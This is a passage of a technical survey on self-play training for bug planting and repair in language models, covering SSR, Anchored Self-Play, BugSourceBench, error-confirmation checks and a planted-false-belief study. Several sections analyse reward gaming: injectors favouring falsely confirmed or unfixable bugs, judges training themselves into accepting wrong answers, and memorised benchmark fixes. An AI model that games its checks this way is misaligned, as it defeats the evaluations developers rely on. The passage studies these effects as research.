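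### The benchmarks and two later reproductions

SWE-Bench Pro also had faulty tasks. After SSR's evaluation, Dan and colleagues reviewed all 731 public tasks and repaired or removed 480. Of the 391 they repaired and kept, 228 had faults in the grading or the container, and 119 had tests that required something the instructions didn't mention. Such faults affect every model tested, so they don't necessarily favour SSR, but they make differences between models harder to see. Claude Opus 5 solves 99.4% of the tasks on the repaired benchmark, so SSR is now of interest as a training method rather than for its model's performance.

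Memorised answers are another concern because OpenAI found that every frontier model it tested could reproduce fixes or exact wording from some problems in SWE-bench Verified. Meta had excluded the SWE-bench repositories, and copies of them, from its agent records. Wei and colleagues also tried self-play on just the 23 repositories from the two benchmarks, using versions older than any test problem. This did no better than training on a larger number of other repositories, so familiarity with the projects seems to matter less than variety.

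Two other teams have rerun SSR with different models as a comparison for their own methods, and both obtained smaller gains. *Socratic-SWE* (Xiao, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) used SSR to train Qwen3.5-9B on 36,000 bugs over three rounds. The model's score on SWE-bench Verified rose by 1.6 points in each of the first two rounds and by 1.2 in the third, and had almost levelled off at 48.0% after five rounds. But SSR did better than the four other self-play methods that the team adapted to software repair, one of which ended below its starting score.

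*SWE-growth* started from only 101 issues and used Qwen3-Coder-30B. The standard deviation between repeated evaluations was 1.3 points, about as large as the total gain.

| Rerun by | Model | SWE-bench Verified, % | SWE-Bench Pro, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xiao and colleagues, three rounds | Qwen3.5-9B | 42.6 → 47.0 | 17.2 → 20.7 |
| *SWE-growth*, two rounds | Qwen3-Coder-30B | – | 27.7 → 29.1 |

A diagnostic in *SWE-growth* suggests one reason for the small gain there. The fixer made four attempts at each of 63 planted bugs. It failed every time on 47 and succeeded every time on three, so 79% of the bugs provided no training signal under GRPO. Both teams also worked at a much smaller scale than Meta and started from finished models, which had presumably already gone through reinforcement learning and had less to gain. Each team wanted to show that its own method was better, so it had little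 reason to tune SSR carefully.

### Three ways to ask for a bug

The wording of the injector's prompt affected how much the fixer learned. Wei and colleagues trained models with three versions of the prompt and measured the share of all 1,231 benchmark problems each model solved. All three models solved more than the starting model.

Simply asking the injector to introduce bugs worked worst. It settled on superficial one-line changes, such as replacing `var = 0` with `var = 1`. That edit also appears on BugLab's fixed list, so the injector, though free to write any bug, ended up producing errors close to those the list had supplied four years earlier. Such changes pass the checks easily, and repairing them requires little understanding of the project.

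The injector gave better results when prompted to delete large pieces of code, or the whole contents of files, while keeping the project able to run. The fixer then has to work out what the missing code did, using the tests and the code that relied on it.

The best results came from choosing at random between the removal prompt and one that draws on the version history. The history prompt has the injector search old commits for words such as "fix" and "crash", bring back the code from before the change, and adjust whatever no longer fits, such as a function that has since been renamed. Many of these bugs are therefore mistakes that programmers made. They also reintroduce human data into the self-play, since somebody had to find and fix each of those mistakes first.

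Wei and colleagues describe the differences between the prompts as subtle. If both benchmarks are equally noisy, the noise on the combined set should be about 1.3 points, so the ranking of the prompts is less certain than the finding that all three helped. The best version mixes two kinds of bug while the others use one, so its advantage could come from the greater variety as well as from the realism of the old mistakes.

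### No practice at deciding whether a bug exists

The fixer practises part of a critic's job. The tests show what the program should do but not which file is at fault, so the fixer has to find the error before repairing it. But like other fixers, it never has to decide whether there is an error, because its prompt states that the code fails the tests and includes the tests that the injector had weakened to hide the bug.

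The benchmarks do not test whether a model can notice an unreported bug either, because their tasks include a written issue describing the problem. A model could gain 10.4 points on SWE-bench Verified without getting any better at this.

A developer could use SSR's five files to test unaided detection by giving a critic either the original repository or the damaged one with its weakened tests, then asking whether it contains a bug and where. The bug patch shows the correct answer. Bugs from the history prompt would suit this test better than deleted code, which a critic might recognise by the gap it leaves. The original repositories can also contain bugs of their own, like those BugLab's critic found in published packages. A scoring program that assumed the original code was correct would count each such discovery as a false alarm.

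## Keeping generated bugs close to real ones

Self-play SWE-RL obtains some realistic bugs by reintroducing old ones from a project's history, and BugLab restricts its injector to a short list of edits. In *Anchored Self-Play for Code Repair*, presented at ICML in July 2026, Caroline Choi and colleagues at Stanford University let the injector make any change to a program. They measured how this affects the repair of bugs from other sources, and designed Anchored Self-Play (ASP) to keep the generated bugs close to a small set of reference bugs.

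The mismatch between inserted and real bugs predates language-model injectors. *On Distribution Shift in Learning-based Bug Detectors* (2022) reports that detectors trained on inserted bugs could score above 90% on test sets of similar bugs, yet fewer than 10% of their warnings were correct when they scanned real repositories. The paper's remedy was to train on inserted bugs first and then on real ones. In self-play, the mismatch can also grow during training because the injector keeps changing its bugs.

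### Free edits and a band of difficulty

Choi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct on 900 tasks from BigCodeBench, a collection of short Python tasks that rely heavily on common libraries. Each task comes with unit tests and a correct solution. The injector reads the task and the solution and writes four altered versions of the solution. An altered version counts as a valid bug if it runs and fails at least one test.

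The fixer makes four attempts to repair each valid bug. The solve rate ρ is the share of those attempts that pass all the tests, and it determines the injector's reward:

| Outcome | Injector's reward |
|---|---|
| The program does not run, or it passes every test | −1 |
| One, two or three of the four repairs succeed (ρ from 0.25 to 0.75) | +1 |
| All four repairs succeed, or none does | −0.2 |

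A bug that the fixer repairs in three of four attempts gets the same reward as one that it repairs in only one. On average, though, the reward is highest for bugs that the fixer repairs about half the time. Such a bug has an 87.5% chance of being repaired in one to three of the four attempts, compared with 34% for a bug that the fixer repairs 10% or 90% of the time.

This reward doesn't depend on whether a programmer could have made the mistake. In the pencil shop example, the injector could delete the line that subtracts the broken pencils, or it could add a line that returns the wrong number only when exactly 12 boxes arrive. Either edit can make a test fail, but only the first looks like an accident.

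### The same tasks with bugs from four sources

To find out whether practice on the injector's bugs carries over to others, the team built BugSourceBench. It has four versions of each task, which differ only in where the faulty program comes from:

- Human bugs: two annotators made one to four small edits to the correct solution, imitating slips such as a wrong constant or a missing edge case.
- Human-edited bugs: GPT-5 mini wrote a wrong solution, and the annotators edited it while keeping it wrong.
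- Qwen bugs: Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct tried to solve the task and failed.
- gpt-oss bugs: gpt-oss-20b, a stronger open-weight model, tried and failed.

The main test set has 127 tasks and 508 bugs. The tasks and tests are the same for every source, so a difference in repair rates can't come from harder tasks, but it can come from how much of the program is correct. A program with a human bug is still mostly correct, while a failed attempt may be wrong throughout. This probably explains why GPT-5.2, given the test output, repaired 67.7% of the human bugs but only 44.9% of the Qwen bugs.

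Annotators planted the human bugs on request, so these bugs show what two people thought a realistic mistake looks like. Only the two sets of failed attempts consist entirely of unintended mistakes, and models made those mistakes.

### Better against each other, worse on other bugs

Choi and colleagues first checked that the injector and the fixer both improve in plain self-play, which uses no reference bugs. When they froze one fixer and gave it bugs from successive stages of the injector's training, it repaired fewer and fewer of them. When they froze an injector instead, later versions of the fixer repaired more of its bugs.

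On BugSourceBench, however, the fixer's results rose early in training and then fell, most steeply on bugs that people had made or edited. The team attributes the fall to drift, in which the injector's bugs became less like the benchmark's while the fixer kept getting better at fixing them.

Overfitting probably isn't the main cause of the weakness, though ten passes through the same 900 tasks could have caused some. ASP trained on the same tasks, and its results stayed higher and steadier. Sharing one set of weights between the players isn't the cause either, since the team found the same weakness when it trained two separate models.

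The size of the fall is harder to establish. In the main comparison, plain self-play repaired 63.7% of the human bugs, more than the untrained model's 58.3%. But the team used 81 further tasks to choose which checkpoint to test, which can hide a later decline. In the comparison of shared and separate weights, plain self-play with shared weights repaired only 31.7% of the human bugs. The paper doesn't explain the difference. If the lower figure comes from a late checkpoint, drift cut the fixer's repair rate on these bugs by about half.

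### Reference bugs for the fixer, a similarity reward for the injector

ASP's reference pool contains 900 bugs, a quarter from each source, on tasks outside the test set. The training program uses them in two ways.

One way to keep generated bugs close to real ones is reference mixing, which replaces the injector's bug with a reference bug on some training tasks. The fixer practises on the reference bug, but the injector doesn't learn from these tasks because it didn't write the bug. When the injector was updated on them anyway, the average repair rate fell from 36.1% to 33.6%.

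The other is a reward for similarity. Like APRM's confirmation check, the training program measures similarity with embeddings. It compares the edit that made the bug with the edits behind the reference bugs, averages the similarity to the five nearest, and rescales the result to a score sim(b) between 0 and 1. It also keeps a running baseline B, which follows the injector's recent average:

B_t = β × B_(t−1) + (1 − β) × (average of sim over the current batch)

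reward of a valid bug = reward from the table above + λ × clip(sim(b) − B_t)

Here β is 0.99, λ is 0.2, and "clip" limits values to a fixed range. With a baseline of 0.5, a bug inside the difficulty band earns 1.04 if its similarity is 0.7 and 0.98 if it is 0.4.

The similarity term can shift the comparison between two bugs by at most 0.2. A bug inside the band leads one outside it by 1.2, so similarity cannot make up for the wrong difficulty. The term works as a tie-breaker, but GRPO can greatly amplify its effect. When all four bugs are inside the band, with similarities of 0.7, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4, their rewards differ by no more than 0.06, but dividing by the standard deviation turns them into advantages of +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. In plain self-play, the same four bugs would earn equal rewards and give the injector no training signal.

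According to the paper, the running baseline makes the reward more stable. Its effect should be small, though, because the training program subtracts the same number from the similarity of every valid bug, and that number cancels out when GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward. The baseline matters only if a value gets clipped, or if some of the four bugs in the group are invalid and have no similarity term.

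### Repair rates with one remedy and with both

The next table gives the percentage of bugs that each fixer repaired in a single attempt.

| Training | Human | Human-edited | Qwen | gpt-oss | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.3 | 30.8 | 7.1 | 7.0 | 25.8 |
| Frozen injector, with reference mixing | 58.3 | 30.7 | 10.2 | 12.6 | 27.9 |
| Plain self-play | 63.7 | 31.5 | 8.7 | 12.6 | 29.1 |
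| Self-play with reference mixing | – | – | – | – | 29.5 |
| Self-play with similarity reward | – | – | – | – | 30.9 |
| ASP (both remedies) | 65.0 | 37.0 | 21.3 | 21.3 | 36.1 |

(The paper's discussion gives 30.8% and 30.7% as results on human bugs, but they belong to the human-edited ones.)

ASP repaired about 36 more of the 508 bugs than plain self-play, a lead of 7.0 percentage points. *Anchoring Self-Play for Code Repair*, by Choi, Kaya and colleagues, gives the lead as 7.2 points in its conference abstract. About 27 of the extra repairs were to the two models' failed attempts, seven were to human-edited bugs, and only two were to human bugs. ASP therefore helped least on human bugs, where the training curves had shown some of the worst drift, perhaps because the choice of checkpoint had already offset that drift for plain self-play.

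Mixing alone adds only 0.4 points, and the similarity reward alone adds only 1.8. Choi and colleagues suggest that the two remedies solve different problems, since the similarity reward changes the bugs the injector writes and mixing keeps the fixer training on realistic ones. That is plausible, but with 508 bugs each average has a standard error of about two points, so the separate effects could be zero.

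The evidence for the combined gain is stronger. A second embedding model gave an average of 36.4%, and ASP beat plain self-play by 8.9 points when the starting model was DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B-Instruct. The reference bugs alone can't explain the gain, because the fixer trained against a frozen injector also trained on them and reached only 27.9%. Restricting the injector to a fixed set of edits gave an average of 23.4%, which was worse than no training at all.

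The improvement also depends on the kind of mistake. ASP repaired 29% of the bugs that misuse a library function, compared with 18% for plain self-play. It did no better on bugs involving wrong values, where every version repaired 36% or 37%. When the ASP fixer assisted a larger model, DeepSeek-Coder-33B, two rounds of repair raised the larger model's success rate from 29.5% to 43.3%, compared with 37.8% for the plain self-play fixer.

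### How many reference bugs, and which ones

As few as 50 reference bugs, about a dozen from each source, improved the results. Larger pools helped further, mainly with the failed attempts by models.

The team also varied the pool's contents. The paper seems to have swapped the averages for the two restricted pools, so the averages here come from the individual results.

| Reference pool | Human | Human-edited | Qwen | gpt-oss | Average |
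|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain self-play) | 63.7 | 31.5 | 8.7 | 12.6 | 29.1 |
| Human bugs only | 67.5 | 37.8 | 11.8 | 11.0 | 32.0 |
| Language-model bugs only | 65.4 | 41.7 | 13.4 | 17.3 | 34.4 |
| All four sources | 65.0 | 37.0 | 21.3 | 21.3 | 36.1 |

Choi and colleagues conclude that a developer can steer training by choosing the reference bugs. The evidence for this is thin on human bugs, because results for the three pools differ by only about three repairs. A closer match also did not always help, since the mixed pool did better on language-model bugs than the pool of language-model bugs did. Variety therefore seems to matter too.

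Results on DebugBench, a separate collection of 1,340 faulty Python programs, give better support for matching. After training on BigCodeBench tasks, ASP repaired 60.3% of these programs and plain self-play 58.7%. When the team trained and tested on separate parts of DebugBench, ASP's lead grew to 7.6 points.

A generated bug can resemble reference bugs and still be unrealistic. The paper compares two bugs in a function that draws bar charts and returns a list of file names. In the one from the trained ASP injector, the function doesn't remove duplicate names and raises an error instead of creating a missing folder, both believable oversights. But it also returns the word "error" in place of the file names, which hardly anyone would do by accident.

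The paper acknowledges that its measure of realism depends on a fixed embedding model and a limited pool, and suggests a trained judge of bug style or human preferences as stronger signals. It also notes that single Python functions leave out much of real debugging, such as finding a fault spread over several files or dealing with a project's dependencies.

### Games without reference bugs

Without a sample of real bugs, a developer could use neither remedy and would probably not notice the drift. Both tests against frozen opponents gave good results while results on BugSourceBench were falling. Several of the earlier games could have the same problem, since they measure the injector only by its success against critics. A small sample from PRM800K could serve as the reference pool for mathematics, and one from RAGTruth for document-based answers. If 50 examples were enough there too, developers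 would need few human labels.

Researchers have tried other kinds of anchor in related games, in which one model writes problems and another solves them. In *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision*, Yu, Liang and colleagues (2025) put up to five human-written questions into the problem writer's prompt and also trained the solver on such questions. With about 2,300 human-written questions, Qwen3-8B averaged 55.1% on nine benchmarks, compared with 53.7% without an anchor. Without the anchor, the problem writer's questions became less varied within 50 training steps and later grew much longer. The paper also describes a similarity term like ASP's, but its printed reward formula omits it.

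A judge can at least partly replace the examples. In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (Bailey, Wen and colleagues, 2026), one model wrote practice theorems and a frozen judge scored how clean they were and how closely they related to an unsolved target theorem. Without the judge, over 80% of the practice theorems ended in a chain of alternatives joined by "or", compared with under 10% of the targets. Yet removing the judge lowered the estimated long-run share of targets solved only from 67.1% to 65.5%, so drastic-looking drift may do little harm. The judge still needed human guidance, since the team wrote its instructions after reading many generated problems and noting their flaws. It also needed the target theorems for comparison.

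*CompassPlay* (2026) estimates how useful a task is instead of measuring how similar its wording is. It computes the direction in which training on a new task would move the solver's weights, and rewards the task if this matches the direction for a set of reference problems. With 32 mathematics problems as the reference, a model trained on self-made coding tasks scored 1.5 points higher on coding and 2.7 points higher on mathematics than one trained with a reward for difficulty alone. A developer could apply the same method to planted bugs, using real repairs as the reference.

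In a second experiment, on theorem proving, the problem writer had access to its reference theorem. After 75 rounds, 96% of its eligible problems were near-copies of that theorem. Multiplying the reward by a measure of novelty suppressed the copying. ASP's injector receives only the task and the correct program, which should make copying harder, but its similarity reward doesn't include a measure of novelty.

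Another approach is to collect bugs that a model introduces by accident, which requires no reference bugs. *BugPilot* (Sonwane, White and colleagues, 2025) had Claude Sonnet 4 add new features to existing projects and kept the versions in which it accidentally broke a test. The mix of error types was closer to that of human bugs than when the same model planted bugs on purpose. However, the accidental bugs were much larger than real bugs, changing 4.2 files on average, compared with 1.2 for the real bugs in SWE-bench Verified.

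The training results are mildly encouraging. A 32B model already trained on other bugs solved 49.9% of SWE-bench Verified. Further training on 1,200 successful repairs of accidental bugs raised its score to 51.9%, while the same amount of training on planted bugs did not change the score. But with a 14B model, training on accidental bugs lowered the score slightly, from 41.1% to 40.4%.

This method is hard to use in self-play because rewarding the injector for broken tests gives it a reason to break them on purpose, and its bugs are then no longer accidents. Sonwane and colleagues also point out that the method would stop producing bugs if the model learned to add features without breaking anything.

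## How a planted error is confirmed to be an error

Anchored Self-Play makes generated bugs look more like real ones, but a program still counts as buggy only if it fails a test. Every error game relies on some check of this kind. If the check labels harmless work as an error, it teaches the critic something untrue. If it passes a real error as harmless, the critic never practises on that error, and many games penalise the injector for making it.

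### The mistakes each check allows

| Check | Harmless work that it confirms as an error | Real error that it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Unit tests | A function returns the right items in another order, and the test compares the order too | A function crashes on an empty list, and no test tries one |
| Reference answer | A solution gives 160 pencils as "13 dozen and 4", and the program expects "160" | Two slips cancel out: 12 × 15 = 170, then 170 − 20 = 160 |
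| Repeated completions | A step is valid but awkward, and the solver happens to fail every time | The solver notices a wrong step and repairs it |
| Text-based gates | A true answer calls William Crookes British, a word missing from the passages | An answer invents a relation between two people whom the passages name |
| Model judge | A proof is correct but uses a method that the judge doesn't recognise | A fluent solution reaches a wrong answer that the judge finds plausible |

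People usually write the tests and reference answers, so a developer can make these checks more accurate by adding tests or accepting more forms of an answer. Text-based gates take little compute, but an injector can learn which words get past them. Mistakes from completions and judges are harder to predict because they depend on the model's abilities.

*The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) compares human labels, a model judge's labels and completion-based labels as training data for step critics. On ProcessBench, the critic trained on human labels did best despite having the least data, the one trained on the judge's labels came second, and the one trained on completion-based labels did worst despite having the most. All three sets of labels were for ordinary solutions. Labeling is easier in an error game, because each altered step can be compared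 with an original that led to the right answer.

### Repeated completions

Suppose an injector makes a harmless change, after which a solver still reaches the right answer with probability q. The chance that all N completions fail anyway is

P(false confirmation) = (1 − q)^N

With q = 0.3, this risk is 24% for four completions and about 6% for eight. Chen and colleagues don't give N, the number of completions they ran, so readers can't calculate the risk for SPC. They also report no human check of the errors their rule confirmed.

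A rewording is unlikely to be mistaken for an error, because it should leave the success rate unchanged. If that rate is 75%, four completions all fail only 0.4% of the time. The risk comes from valid changes that make the remaining work harder, such as replacing a neat substitution with a long expansion.

SPC also requires at least 75% of completions from the original step to succeed, which makes it less likely that a harmless change is confirmed as an error. If the solver's success rate is 30% both before and after the change, the original step passes this condition by luck in 8.4% of cases with four completions. The chance that it passes and all four completions from the altered step then fail is 2.0%.

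Using more completions reduces false confirmations but makes the check miss more real errors, because the check accepts a wrong step if the solver recovers from it even once. If the solver recovers with probability r on each of N completions, the check misses the error with probability 1 − (1 − r)^N.

| Completions | Valid but awkward step wrongly confirmed, q = 0.3 | Real error missed, r = 0.05 | Real error missed, r = 0.2 |
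|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 24% | 19% | 59% |
| 8 | 6% | 34% | 83% |
| 16 | 0.3% | 56% | 97% |

The errors such a check confirms aren't necessarily the subtlest. A solver may repair an obvious slip immediately but follow a misreading of the problem to the end.

Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, compared step labels based on completions with the human labels in PRM800K's test set. They counted a step as wrong only if every completion failed. With seven solvers, the two sets of labels agreed on only 61.0% to 66.5% of steps. SPC's rule should do better because it also tests the original step, but given these figures, its lack of a human check is a real gap.

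Xie and colleagues then used a language model to discard completions that had succeeded only by correcting the step in question. With a 7B model as the filter, agreement rose to between 66.7% and 69.3%. A critic trained on the original labels scored an average F1 of 30.4 on ProcessBench, and one trained on the filtered labels scored 44.3. In a further stage, labels that the critic's scores strongly contradicted were replaced by those scores, which raised the average F1 to 57.4. This replacement would be risky in an error game, because the critic's scores also contradict the labels of well-hidden errors.

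Whether false confirmations or missed errors are more common depends on the solver. In *SCAN*, Ding, Shi and colleagues (2025) ran eight completions per step on ProcessBench with four solvers. On problems that a solver rarely got right, it often failed after correct steps, so the labels put the first error too early. The more capable Qwen solver often repaired wrong steps on problems that were easy for it, so the labels put the error too late or missed it. SPC mostly used problems that its solvers often failed, so false confirmations are the greater danger there and the 75% condition matters more.

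Ding and colleagues correct for the solver's ability by dividing its success rate after a step by its success rate on the whole problem and capping the result at 1. If the solver gets a problem right 30% of the time, a step from which it succeeds 30% of the time scores 1. A developer could also treat a very low success rate as suspicious instead of accepting a step after one success. *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models* (2026) reports that steps from which only a few completions succeed tend to affect training like wrong steps labeled correct, since the successes often come from later self-correction.

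### How the game magnifies false labels

False confirmations may have contributed to SPC's failed second round, because they make up a larger share of a critic's apparent misses as the critic improves. In an invented example, a check confirms 100 errors, but five are harmless changes. The critic catches 80% of the 95 real errors and rightly accepts 90% of the harmless changes. It therefore misses 19 real errors and accepts 4.5 harmless changes on average, so about 19% of the "errors" that get past the critic are false.

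If the critic improves and catches 95% of the real errors, it misses only 4.75 of them but still accepts 4.5 harmless changes, so about half of the changes it accepts are now harmless. If it caught every real error, it would lose points only for correctly accepting harmless changes.

Harmless changes wrongly confirmed as errors have a disproportionate effect, because when the critic correctly accepts one, the scoring records a win for the injector and a mistake by the critic. If five of 100 confirmed errors are actually harmless, a critic that catches the 95 real errors and accepts the other five changes earns 95 − 5 = 90 points under the usual scoring, while one that reports an error in all 100 earns 100. Including unaltered steps discourages the critic from reporting errors everywhere, but a critic that recognises the injector's style can still report every altered step and accept the unaltered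 ones.

GRPO can give a false label an especially large effect on training. If a correct step is labelled as an error and the critic rightly accepts it in seven of eight attempts, GRPO reinforces the one mistaken report seven times as strongly as it discourages each correct verdict.

The injector's incentives change too. Under Chen's rewards, it does best with whatever most often passes the check and survives the critic. When the critic catches 80% of real errors, a confirmed one wins 20% of the time. An awkward but valid step with q = 0.3 passes a check of four completions 24% of the time, and the critic accepts it 90% of the time, so it wins 21.6% of the time. Valid steps of this kind have become the better choice. With eight completions, they win 5.2% of the time, so they only become the better choice once the critic catches about 95% of real errors. (This assumes that the original steps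 meet the 75% condition and that the check confirms every real error. If it misses some, the injector has reason to switch sooner.)

A developer could reduce the problem with little extra compute by rechecking only the planted errors that the critic does not flag, about 24 of the 100 in the first illustration. Sixteen new completions would wrongly confirm the awkward step only 0.3% of the time, although they would also clear more real errors. Extra completions only help when the solver fails by chance. If it misinterprets a valid step and fails every time, q is zero and more completions will not reveal the false label.

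### A false belief in the answer key

*When Can Self-Play Fix a False Belief?* (Chauhan, Rajput and Kosaraju, 2026) tested what happens when the model that supplies the answer key shares the learner's mistake. The training loop has no injector or critic. A model writes tasks, something supplies the answers, and the model trains on its own solutions that match those answers. This raises the same question as an error game, which is whether the check measures the truth or only agreement with the model.

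They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-Base to misread two common phrases. It learned to read "at most n" as "less than n", and to count "the k-th smallest" from zero, so it gave the second-smallest number when asked for the first-smallest. A stronger version of the training used 500 examples per misreading in each of two formats, and a weaker one used 100. The model misread "at most" in 92% of its answers after the stronger training and 75% after the weaker, and misread "k-th smallest" in at least 99% after either.

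In each round, the researchers asked the model for 3,000 tasks. For each task, it wrote a one-sentence specification, a program to perform it, and an input. Eight separate attempts at each task then used only the specification and the input. For example, a task might be to count how many of the prices 4, 7, 9 and 12 are at most 9. The correct answer is three, but a model that misreads "at most" gives two.

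The answer key came from running either the model's own program or one that the original model had written for the same specification before anyone planted the misreadings. A control group practised on other topics. The table shows the percentage of right answers on "at most" questions where the list includes the limit itself.

| Run | Before self-play | Own program, three rounds | Original model's program, three rounds | Control, three rounds |
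|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong planting, run 1 | 3 | 0 | 58 | 2 |
| Strong planting, run 2 | 3 | 1 | 28 | 2 |
| Weak planting, run 1 | 5 | 2 | 23 | 4 |
| Weak planting, run 2 | 5 | 3 | 29 | 4 |

The model's own program gave the misread answer on all 1,302 "at most" tasks that Chauhan and colleagues audited. Each program ran correctly but carried out the wrong instruction. The researchers admit this was nearly inevitable, since they had trained the model to write such programs. The comparison with an independent answer key is more useful, because that key raised the share of right answers in all four runs, to 88% after six rounds in the first.

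Running code worked much better for correcting mistakes about what code does. Before training, the model usually rounded 54.5 up to 55, but Python rounds ties to the nearest even number, which gives 54. On questions that reveal this mistake, the model's share of wrong answers fell from about 61% to 4% after three rounds of training with answer keys produced by running the code. Because the keys came from Python's output, the model's mistaken belief about rounding couldn't affect them.

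### A correct key that changes nothing

For "k-th smallest", the original model's program gave the right key on 395 of 428 tasks in one opening round, yet the rate of misreading barely changed. The loop trained only on tasks that the model solved in one to seven of its eight attempts, a range that Chauhan and colleagues call the pass band. If a model gives the right answer 1% of the time, it fails all eight attempts on 92% of tasks, which the loop then discards.

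Only one "k-th smallest" task entered training in that first round, and only 28 did in the sixth. By then, the share of answers with the misreading had fallen only from 100% to 96%. A critic trained with GRPO has the same problem if it never catches a certain kind of planted error, however reliable the check is.

The obstacle can weaken during training. In one later run, the misreading rate fell to 61% after six rounds, and it began falling when only eight "k-th smallest" tasks had entered training. The researchers don't know why.

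### Replacing one wrong rule with another

As the model stopped misreading "at most", it began to make a new mistake when the limit wasn't in the list. When asked to count the prices that are at most 16, it might include 17. In the first run, such overcounts rose from 7% to 38% of answers after three rounds and 46% after six. The old misreading had not caused errors on these questions, because "less than 16" and "at most 16" give the same count when no price is exactly 16.

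The training tasks offered almost no evidence against the new rule. Of 10,924 "at most" tasks, only four had a list that didn't contain the limit. In all the others, counting up to the next value at or above the limit gave the right answer. The model also trained on some faulty reasoning, because the loop selected solutions by final answer. Of 840 solutions whose reasoning the researchers could parse, 11% listed a value above the limit and still reached the right count.

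Other replacement rules were less consistent. After training on Python's remainder operator, the model often added the divisor when the two numbers had different signs, even when the division was exact and the remainder should have been zero. But the same error also appeared in one control run. A new rounding mistake appeared in only one of two runs.

If the planted errors all change "at most" to "less than", a critic could learn to report any comparison at the limit as an error. A test made up of similar errors would show only improvement. To detect this mistake, a developer would also need correct examples that resemble the errors, such as programs whose specification requires "less than".

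Chauhan and colleagues tried to fill the gap by asking the model for lists that didn't contain the limit. It wrote no such list in the 2,061 tasks they could check, whereas the original model wrote one in 27% of its tasks. Both models often changed the specification instead, for example by adding that "the cap itself does not count". An independent program that follows such a specification also excludes the limit, so its key agrees with the misreading and can't correct for a mistake built into the task.

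### When the check shares the model's blind spot

Suppose a shop sends orders of at most 10 boxes by post, but the model writing the tests misreads the rule as fewer than 10. A correct program that sends an order of 10 boxes by post will fail the tests, so the check will confirm an error that isn't there. A program that makes the same mistake as the tests will pass, so the check will miss a real error. If the critic started from the same model, it will probably agree with the tests in both cases and get a high score despite being wrong.

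Having the model write its tests after the code adds to the risk. Chauhan and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis in which such tests caught 14% of faults, compared with 25% for independently written ones. Games that use human-written tests or reference solutions are less exposed to this risk. In Yang and colleagues' game, by contrast, the injector and the critic both start from a single base model, which also looks for other wordings of the known answer and writes the examples of faithful text. If that model doesn't recognise another name for the known answer, several of these steps could go wrong at once.

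Using a different model helps only if it doesn't make the same mistake. The original model in the false-belief study had none of the planted misreadings, but it sometimes counted from zero on its own. It did so in 5–8% of its "k-th smallest" programs in the strong runs and 26–34% in the weak ones. The researchers also knew in advance which mistakes to look for, so their gains are an upper limit on what a developer could expect from an independent model chosen without that knowledge. The study covers only one small model and a few runs.

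Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, found that judges from several model families can accept the same convincing errors. Qwen3-4B answered grade-school mathematics problems without written reasoning and trained on its own judgements of the answers. The share of answers it accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were correct stayed at about 20%. Judges from the Llama and Gemma families also accepted more of the wrong answers after this training. A panel of Qwen, Llama and Gemma judges that required all three to agree still accepted 55% of the wrong answers in one run, and 65% on average over three runs. The problem was much smaller when the model could reason in writing, because it made fewer mistakes.

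If such a panel were used to confirm planted errors, it would classify many of the most convincing ones as harmless. A developer could confirm an error whenever any one judge objects, as this panel effectively does, but each added judge produces more false confirmations. If three judges each wrongly and independently object to 5% of correct work, at least one will object to about 14% of it.

The order in which a judge works mattered more than its model family. The Qwen judge accepted 71.9% of wrong answers even when told to recompute the answer and reject if uncertain. It accepted only 1.2% when Zhou made it write down its own answer before comparing, with the proposed answer still in view. A truly independent judge accepts a wrong answer only if it makes the same mistake, so its false acceptance rate can't exceed its own error rate on those problems, which was about 7% here.

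Having a judge write its own solution first works only if the judge can solve the problem and a program can compare the answers. On programming problems, this helped an 8B judge choose among 16 candidates but made a 1.7B judge slightly worse, because most of the smaller judge's solutions were wrong. A judge of news summaries would need to write something else first, such as a list of the facts that the article supports.

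## Whether an improving injector provides a curriculum

A confirmation check can establish that a planted error is real, but not that it is worth training on. A critic learns little from an error it catches every time. Self-play is supposed to keep training useful by having the injector make harder errors as the critic or fixer improves. Yang and colleagues call this a dynamic curriculum, and *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* makes the same claim for SSR. There is good evidence that injectors learn to make harder errors, but much weaker evidence that the extra difficulty is what improves the critic or fixer.

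### Two earlier games with adjustable tasks

Sukhbaatar, Lin and colleagues (2017), in *Intrinsic Motivation and Automatic Curricula via Asymmetric Self-Play*, trained two versions of one agent, Alice and Bob, in simulated worlds. Alice changes something, for example by opening a door, and Bob has to either undo the change, which resembles bug repair, or repeat what Alice did. Bob's reward is −γ × t_B and Alice's is γ × max(0, t_B − t_A), where t_B and t_A are the numbers of steps they take and γ is a scaling factor. Alice gets more reward when Bob is slow but less for each step it takes itself, so it does best with the simplest task that Bob cannot yet do. In a maze with a key, a door and a light, Alice at first touched nothing, then changed one object, and later two and three. An Alice that moved at random never changed more than one. In a corridor with 25 positions, the random Alice's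 tasks helped Bob at first but held Bob back later, because they never required a long walk.

*Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) addresses the problem of task-setters that make impossible tasks. If a program that builds mazes is rewarded only when the learner fails, it can wall off the goal. The paper's method, PAIRED, adds a second learner and rewards the maze builder for regret, estimated as the second learner's best result minus the first learner's average result. Neither learner can solve an impossible maze, so its regret is zero. To earn a reward, the builder has to find mazes that the second learner can solve and the first cannot. On two difficult hand-designed mazes, agents trained with PAIRED succeeded in 40% and 18% of trials. Agents trained against a builder rewarded only for failure succeeded in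 10% and 0%, and agents trained in random mazes never succeeded.

### Errors that nobody can find

An injector with a pure win-or-lose reward has the same incentive as the builder of impossible mazes. Its expected reward falls steadily as the solve rate rises, so it does best with errors that its opponent never finds or repairs. In the pencil shop's software, it could delete a table of delivery charges. The tests would fail, confirming the bug, but the fixer could not restore the charges without another record of them.

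How much this matters depends on how the opponent learns. BugLab also used a win-or-lose objective, but its critic trained directly on the known repair, so it learned even from bugs it missed. A critic or fixer trained with GRPO can learn from an injected error only if at least one of its attempts succeeds.

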